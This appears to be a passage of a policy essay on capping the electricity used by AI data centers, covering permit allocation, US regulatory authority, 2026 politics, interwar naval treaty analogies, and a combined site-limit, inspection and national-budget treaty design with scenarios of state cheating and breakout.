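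| Free tradable permits | 200 MW, $2.88 billion | 400 MW, $3.52 billion | 200 MW, $1.2 billion | $0 |

An auction and tradable permits distribute the electricity among companies in the same way, and the total gain is $7.6 billion either way. Without trading, the gain is $6.08 billion, because A keeps electricity that B and C could use more profitably. The public receives most of the gain under an auction, but the established companies keep it if the permits are free, so they would probably lobby for free permits.

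The example assumes that A is willing to sell. As the only company with permits to spare, A could hold out for almost $10 million per megawatt, or refuse to sell to C at any price to keep a competitor out. This is a serious risk in an industry with only a few leading developers. The government could reduce it by auctioning some of the permits itself and limiting how many each company may hold.

Profit is also a poor guide to safety. An auction would favor the company that earns the most per megawatt, whether that company is serving customers or training a model that the treaty was meant to prevent.

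A formula based on existing use also needs a reference year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 28% of the computing used by the five leading American developers at the end of 2025. If the government divided these companies' allowance in the same proportions, OpenAI would get 28% of it, however much it had built since. A later date would favor the companies that had grown fastest, and if the government announced the date in advance, companies would rush to switch on as many chips as possible before it.

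Somebody would also have to decide whether permits belong to landlords or tenants. If the owner of the Abilene site received them, OpenAI could lose its power allowance when its lease ended. If OpenAI received them, it could take them to another landlord and leave the owner with an expensive building that had no permission to run.

### Who has the authority to impose a limit

FERC regulates wholesale electricity and interstate transmission, while states regulate most sales to final customers. This division restricts federal regulators. PJM, for example, wanted to be able to cut power to large new users that hadn't arranged for matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, 2026, and said that the part about cutting power intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

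FERC commissioner David Rosner thought that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers in an emergency, but that state regulators had to make the rules (FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*). If FERC won't let a grid operator choose whom to cut off during a shortage, it is unlikely to claim the authority to ration electricity for AI when there is no shortage.

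States can refuse permits or pause construction, and at least one may already limit the total. The AI Now Institute says Maine caps data centers at 25% of a power provider's sales in the state. A provider that sold 900 GWh to other customers could therefore sell 300 GWh to data centers. Unlike a fixed budget, this allowance would rise if other customers used more. Power that a data center generated for itself would not be part of the provider's sales.

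However, no state can limit the national total, so either rule would need an act of Congress to apply nationwide. Congress would probably rely on its constitutional power to regulate interstate commerce. The US Senate's *GRID Act* (2026), a bill meant to protect electricity customers from data center costs, begins with findings that data centers and their power sources are matters of interstate commerce and substantially affect it. Congress could make the same findings to support a threshold or a budget.

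Congress has also divided a national cap among private companies before, when it capped sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants in 1990. The government gave plants tradable allowances, largely according to how much fuel they had burned in 1985–87, and held back a small share for auction. The law stated that an allowance was not a property right, so Congress can more easily reduce allowances without paying compensation. An AI budget would need a similar provision because the limit would have to fall as chips improved.

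Under a threshold, the government would not have to give out permits, but it might face claims from companies whose sites were already too large. Congress could exempt existing sites, which would leave the largest clusters running. It could instead give their owners several years to shrink them.

### What the politics of 2026 make likely

Most American measures from 2026 deal with who pays for data centers and who has to live near them. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* of March, AI companies promise to build, bring or buy all the power they need and to pay for the necessary grid upgrades. The pledge is voluntary and does not limit how much power they use.

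One of its promises would make a later limit more expensive. Companies agree to pay for the power and equipment that utilities provide for them, even if they don't use them. A company that had arranged for 500 MW and received a budget share of 400 MW would have to keep paying for the other 100 MW, unless it could renegotiate.

In July the White House expanded the data center ratepayer pledge while Congress worked on putting similar protections into law (Patel, 2026, *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*). DOE has since cited the pledge in an argument over PJM's plan to buy 6.8 GW of additional generating capacity, telling FERC that large users must fund the power plants they need (Howland, 2026, *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*). In November PJM proposed reviewing requests from large users and power plants together within a year (Howland, 2026,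 *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Federal policy is thus to supply data centers faster, provided other customers don't pay for it.

Many voters want fewer data centers. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) reports that towns or counties in at least 14 states had paused construction by December 2025. In the elections of November 3, 2026, voters approved 39 measures that restrict data centers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it will protect local resources*. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and the incoming governors of Texas and Georgia have called for pausing data center development (Gil, *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout*).

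Local opposition disrupted at least 45 data center projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, according to a count cited by Bass (2026) in *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash*. But opponents mostly object to electricity bills, water use and noise, and a company can often answer these objections by building somewhere else. The AI Now Institute warns that a local pause may simply push development into the next county.

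A national moratorium would be closer to a budget, because it would resemble Wenger's cap on additional gigawatts, set at zero. But without a complete account, nobody would know the total that the moratorium had frozen.

On November 5, OpenAI published a "National Community Compact". It promises to pay the full cost of its electricity, reduce its use at peak times, avoid nondisclosure agreements with public officials, and publish the electricity use of each site. Those figures would help a foreign government check whether a site exceeds a per-facility threshold. However, the promises apply only to future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres*. They do not cover the Abilene site. OpenAI plans a separate compact for its rented campus in Ohio.

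Reporting requirements therefore have the best prospects in Washington. The EIA has already proposed its survey, and OpenAI is asking governments to write rules like its own into law. Construction pauses are more likely in the states. A federal limit on the size of sites or on their total power would need Trump's signature or two thirds of both houses to override his veto. He has said he opposes anything that would control or stifle the technology.

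## Using a site limit and a national total together

A treaty could limit both the electricity each data center uses and the total used by all of a country's data centers. Between the two world wars, the major naval powers limited both the size of each battleship and each country's total, but at first they limited cruisers, which are smaller and faster warships, only by size. The ships navies then built are the closest thing to a historical test of the two rules.

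### Battleships had two limits and cruisers had one

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 (official text in FCDO, *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924). The treaty limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and capped each navy's total battleship tonnage. It also limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit the number of cruisers (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Washington Naval Treaty*).

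The table shows the limits for the three largest navies, including the totals for cruisers that they agreed on in London in 1930.

| Type of ship | Limit per ship (tons) | US total | British total | Japanese total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | 35,000 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Aircraft carriers, 1922 | 27,000, with a few exceptions | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Cruisers, 1922 | 10,000 | none | none | none |
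| Cruisers, 1930 | 10,000 | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |

The battleship limits forced deep cuts. The treaty listed 28 American ships for disposal, 13 of them unfinished, and stopped nearly all new construction for ten years. It made allowances for existing ships, so Britain kept the 41,200-ton *Hood*. The United States turned two of its unfinished ships into aircraft carriers, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018).

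Navies treated the limit on cruisers as a target. Britain built 13 ships of about 10,000 tons for itself and Australia, and the first American cruiser designed under the treaty displaced 9,100 tons and carried ten 8-inch guns. By 1930 the United States planned to have 23 large cruisers, according to a speech by the British navy minister, A. V. Alexander, reported in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Cruisers were now the most powerful surface warships a navy could build without using up any allowance, though navies would have built cruisers without a treaty, and Britain already had some of nearly 10,000 tons.

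Britain, Japan and the United States failed to agree on cruiser totals in Geneva in 1927. Britain wanted many cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer and larger ones. The three countries reached an agreement in London three years later. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces the agreement, which set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also limited how many cruisers could carry guns larger than 6.1 inches. The United States could have 18, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Alexander told Parliament that Britain would cancel three large cruisers and that Japan would not add to its 12.

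### How navies used the exemptions

The Washington treaty counted an aircraft carrier toward a country's total only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons. Japan designed the carrier *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons, so it would not have counted toward Japan's total. The London treaty ended this exemption by counting carriers of any size.

But the London treaty opened another gap by exempting surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan designed a class of 535-ton torpedo boats with the guns of a much larger ship. They were so top-heavy that one capsized in 1934, and Japan completed only 4 of the 20 it had planned. A reporting floor for data centers would create the same temptation to build just below the threshold, without the design problem that limited Japan's boats.

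The limit on cruisers with large guns also led Japan, the United States and Britain to build big cruisers with many smaller guns, which counted in a different category. Japan declared its four *Mogami*-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, although they were much heavier. It later refitted them with 8-inch guns, which gave it 16 large-gun cruisers instead of 12.

The limits on total tonnage ended before the limits on individual ships. Japan wanted a total equal to those of Britain and the United States, and its delegates walked out of the next conference on January 15, 1936, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The remaining powers dropped the totals and kept the limits on each ship, according to Naval Gazing (2019). The new treaty again limited battleships to 35,000 tons, according to the copy in the National Library of New Zealand. Governments can accept the same limit on each ship without deciding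 which country deserves the larger fleet, but to set totals they have to agree on a ratio. The United States and China would face the same problem with a national power budget.

Countries outside the agreement are another problem for a national total. France and Italy did not accept the London totals, so the treaty let the United States, Britain or Japan exceed its own total if it thought an outsider's shipbuilding threatened its security, and the other two could then expand in proportion. A US-China power budget might need a similar clause. In their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two countries stopped development, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

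### Where ships and data centers differ

The comparison with ships is imperfect, and most of the differences make data centers harder to limit.

- **Combination.** Two cruisers can't join to form a battleship, but two linked data centers can train one model. A limit on each site therefore restrains less than a limit on each ship did.
- **Speed.** A large warship took years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could watch. A company can install chips in an existing building in months.
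- **Aging.** The Washington treaty generally expected battleships to serve for 20 years. AI chips become outdated much sooner.
- **Measurement.** Negotiators had to agree on whether a ship's tonnage included its fuel, much as they would have to agree on whether megawatts include cooling. But a ship's tonnage changes little from hour to hour, while a data center's power draw can change in seconds.

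### A larger total in exchange for inspection

In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as digging canals. It limited each explosion to 150 kilotons. A group of explosions could total up to 1,500 kilotons, but only if the other country could measure each one separately. If a group's total exceeded 150 kilotons, the country setting off the explosions had to admit foreign observers.

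The treaty also defined exactly when explosions counted as a group. Each had to follow the last within five seconds, and lines of no more than 40 km each had to connect all the sites. A rule for data centers could not use such a short interval, because sites can train one model together with half an hour or more between updates.

No one ever tested these provisions in practice, because the Soviet Union carried out its last civilian explosion in 1988, two years before the treaty took effect. They are still a useful model for AI because they allowed a country to exceed the ordinary limit if it accepted closer inspection. A power threshold could similarly require inspectors at large sites instead of banning those sites.

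### Singapore's total and the Dutch site limit

Singapore and the Netherlands have limited data centers, mainly because of pressure on land and electricity. Their rules cover all large data centers, whether or not they run AI.

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when existing ones used about 7% of its electricity. It ended the pause in January 2022 and invited companies to compete for about 60 MW of new capacity. The government received more than 20 proposals and judged them partly on energy efficiency and their expected contribution to the economy. In July 2023 it chose four, from Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance, and raised the new capacity to about 80 MW. In 2024 it announced plans for at least 300 MW more.

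Like the limit Wenger proposed, Singapore's limit applied only to additions, so companies could keep the roughly 1,400 MW they already had. It shows that a government can divide a fixed number of megawatts among private companies without an auction. It also shows how easily a national limit can move construction abroad. Developers built heavily in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the water, where they could still serve customers in Singapore.

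Press reports at the time said each new site could be 10 to 30 MW. If so, the competition was a small example of using a site limit and a total together. The four winners received an average of 20 MW, which is within the reported range, but the average alone doesn't show that they changed their designs to stay within it.

The Dutch government chose a site limit. In February 2022 it froze most new data centers that both covered more than 10 hectares and had a grid connection of at least 70 MW. It exempted two areas, in Groningen and North Holland, that already had very large sites. It later made the restriction permanent.

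Because the rule covers only data centers that meet both conditions, a company can still build a 200 MW data center on 9 hectares. The rule also doesn't limit how many 60 MW sites the country may have. It is unclear whether any developer has sized a Dutch site to avoid the rule. The rule makes sense as a way to protect open land, but a treaty on AI would have to drop the area condition, since a compact site can train a model just as well as a sprawling one.

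### Spreading chips out or gathering them together

A low limit on each site encourages companies to spread their chips over many places, while inspectors would prefer to have them in a few. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would gather nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under that rule, an owner would need about 5,800 separate locations to keep as much unmonitored computing as a 100 MW site holds.

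The draft treaty bans large training runs but not large data centers, so its 16-chip limit pushes owners to move chips into monitored sites. A ban on sites above 100 MW would instead lead them to spread chips across smaller sites. Concentrating a country's chips in a few large sites makes them easier for an enemy to attack.

The table shows how a ban at each level would affect a country that wanted to keep 5 GW of AI data centers. It combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on which sites outsiders can find with the earlier conversion from power to computing.

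| Ban on sites above | Sites needed for 5 GW | Largest run on one site in 100 days (FLOP) | Can outsiders find a site of this size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 5 | 5 × 10²⁷ | yes |
| 100 MW | 50 | 5 × 10²⁶ | yes, and hiding one is difficult |
| 10 MW | 500 | 5 × 10²⁵ | usually, unless someone hides it |
| 1 MW | 5,000 | 5 × 10²⁴ | often not |

A site limit much below 10 MW would be nearly impossible to enforce from outside, because inspectors could easily miss a site using several times the allowed power. Yet a 1 MW site could still exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 19 days. Power limits alone therefore can't enforce the strictest proposals, which is a good reason to track chips instead.

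Deliberate concealment raises the lowest practical site limit. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 10 to 100 MW by their conversion. An operator could disguise the cooling equipment and generate its own power, so the site could not be identified from satellite images or utility records. If these uncertain estimates are right, about 100 MW is the lowest limit that outsiders could enforce with much confidence against a government that hides its sites, and it would still permit a run the size of Grok 4's.

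Spreading hidden chips over more sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. Suppose a government hides 300 MW in 60 sites of 5 MW, and inspectors have a 5% chance of finding each site in a year. If these chances are independent, the probability that they find at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Finding one site would prove that the government had cheated, though it might not lead inspectors to the other 59. The chances of finding each site may also not be independent, because a disguise that works at one site may work at all of them.

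### A combined design

If a treaty requires inspection of sites above a threshold instead of banning them, negotiators can set the threshold lower without forcing companies to break up their data centers. Companies could still keep sites small to avoid inspectors. To prevent this, an AI treaty could limit the share of a country's electricity for AI computing that is used outside inspected sites. The London treaty set a similar limit, allowing no more than 16% of each navy's destroyer tonnage to be in ships of over 1,500 tons.

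The following numbers illustrate such a design for a country with a 5 GW budget.

| Rule | Level | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting floor | 1 MW | The operator declares the site, its owner, its main tenants and its network links, and meters its power. |
| Inspection threshold | 50 MW | Inspectors have permanent access and hourly power readings. |
| Limit on uninspected power | 500 MW | All sites below the inspection threshold together stay under this level. |
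| National total | 5,000 MW | All AI data centers together stay under this level, as a monthly average. |

Inspectors would also enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on each training run at the sites they inspect. They would have to know what the chips at the largest sites were doing, so the design isn't purely a limit on megawatts.

The limit on training runs provides a way to choose the inspection threshold. At the rate used earlier, 1 MW of GB200 hardware performs about 5.2 × 10²² operations a day in training, so a 50 MW site working alone would need

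10²⁷ ÷ (50 × 5.2 × 10²²) ≈ 385 days

to reach the limit. An uninspected site would have to break the rule for more than a year, during which inspectors could discover it. As chips improve, that time would shrink, and negotiators would have to lower the threshold.

The national total keeps the inspectors' work manageable. A total of 5,000 MW allows a country at most 100 sites above 50 MW, and the limit on uninspected power allows at most 500 sites between 1 and 50 MW.

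Inspection also makes the national total more accurate. The next table describes an invented country that complies with every rule. The percentages are assumptions about how well inspectors could measure each group.

| Size of site | Number of sites | Power (MW) | Possible error | Possible error (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50 MW | 30 | 4,400 | 1% | 44 |
| 1 to 50 MW | 40 | 400 | 6% | 24 |
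| Below 1 MW | unknown | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Total | – | 4,900 | 2.4% | 118 |

A 6% error everywhere would total 294 MW. Gathering most of the power into 30 inspected sites reduces the error to 118 MW. The smallest sites use only 2% of the power but account for more than 40% of the remaining error.

### Three ways to break the rules

Suppose a company declares a site at 40 MW, below the threshold for on-site inspectors, then expands it to 150 MW and falsifies the meter. The national total probably wouldn't reveal the hidden 110 MW, which is within the margin of error. The inspection threshold is more useful, because analysts can estimate the site's power from satellite images and compare it with the declared size. Even if they underestimated it by half, they would get 75 MW, which is well above the threshold.

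The expanded site would need about 130 days to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If analysts checked new images every month, they would probably notice the extra cooling equipment before the company had installed all the chips. They would then have several months to demand an inspection. If the company disguised the equipment, analysts could take years to discover it.

**Many linked sites.** The government replaces its 40 medium-sized sites with ten 40 MW sites and secretly trains one model across them. Each site is below the inspection threshold, and the power totals don't change. Together the sites could exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in 48 days.

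None of the power limits would catch this. Inspectors would need a rule that treats linked sites as one, and the declarations of tenants and network links would help them apply it. Quarterly declarations could arrive too late. The London treaty required a navy to report a new ship within a month of starting construction, and an AI treaty would need to require operators to declare a fast link before they switch it on. If operators lied about the links, inspectors would have little other evidence. Ansari notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study measures how often they give false alarms.

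The limit on uninspected power would still reduce the damage. Without it, the government could put nearly all of its 5 GW into sites of just under 50 MW and complete a training run about 50 times as large as Grok 4's in 100 days. With the limit, the ten linked sites could complete a run about four times as large as Grok 4's.

In this scenario, the country slowly exceeds its national total by adding 50 MW a month at sites that already have inspectors. No new site crosses a threshold, and no training run is too large. The total passes the 5,000 MW budget in the third month, but the excess is still within the inspectors' margin of error. By the fifth month they measure 5,150 MW, which exceeds the budget by more than that margin.

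A budget without inspected sites would reveal the excess more slowly, and a limit on each site would never reveal it. Under the budget, a 6% error would make inspectors wait until the ninth month. If they received only annual averages, the first year's figure would be 5,225 MW, which is within the margin of error. They could not prove a violation until the end of the second year, when the country was using 6,100 MW.

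### How quickly a country could break out

A government might obey an agreement for years and then suddenly break it using its permitted equipment. Arms control experts call this *breakout*. The agreement offers little protection if the government can finish a forbidden training run before anyone responds.

The table compares how quickly a country with 5 GW of AI data centers could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

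| Rules in force | Computing used | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP | First warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW ban alone | 50 linked sites | 4 days | unusual traffic between sites, if anyone measures it |
| 5 GW budget alone | one site of 5 GW | 4 days | none, because the run is legal |
| Combined design | inspected sites | 4 days | inspectors see the run or lose access |
| Combined design | uninspected sites | 48 days | undeclared links between sites |

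Under the 100 MW ban, the country can legally prepare for breakout by connecting its sites with fast fiber. If the links are slow, it can use low-communication training. If the loss of quality described earlier can be extrapolated to 50 sites, this would take about twice as much computing, so the equivalent run would take eight or nine days. The ban also doesn't limit how many sites the country can prepare.

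A budget doesn't prevent large runs, so the danger of breakout is a sudden increase in total power. If the treaty doesn't count idle equipment, a country with 7 GW of chips installed could exceed a 5 GW budget by 40% within hours. If the treaty counts rated capacity, the country would have to obtain and install more chips, which would take months and leave more evidence.

The combined design can't stop a government from expelling inspectors and linking its largest sites. But the expulsion would be an immediate warning. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear agreements do. Four days would still be too short for sanctions or negotiations to have much effect.

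Physical changes to the inspected sites would allow more time. Scher and Thiergart would limit the links between groups of chips, so a government would have to rebuild the network before it could train a large model. The Washington treaty similarly required navies to remove or destroy the guns and other essential equipment on unwanted battleships within six months, and to finish scrapping most of the ships within eighteen. Japan's *Mogami* cruisers, by contrast, kept hulls that could carry larger guns, which Japan later installed.

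If negotiators restricted the links between chips at data centers that mainly serve users, but not at a few research sites, a country that suddenly broke the agreement could use only the research sites. With 500 MW across those sites, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 39 days instead of four.
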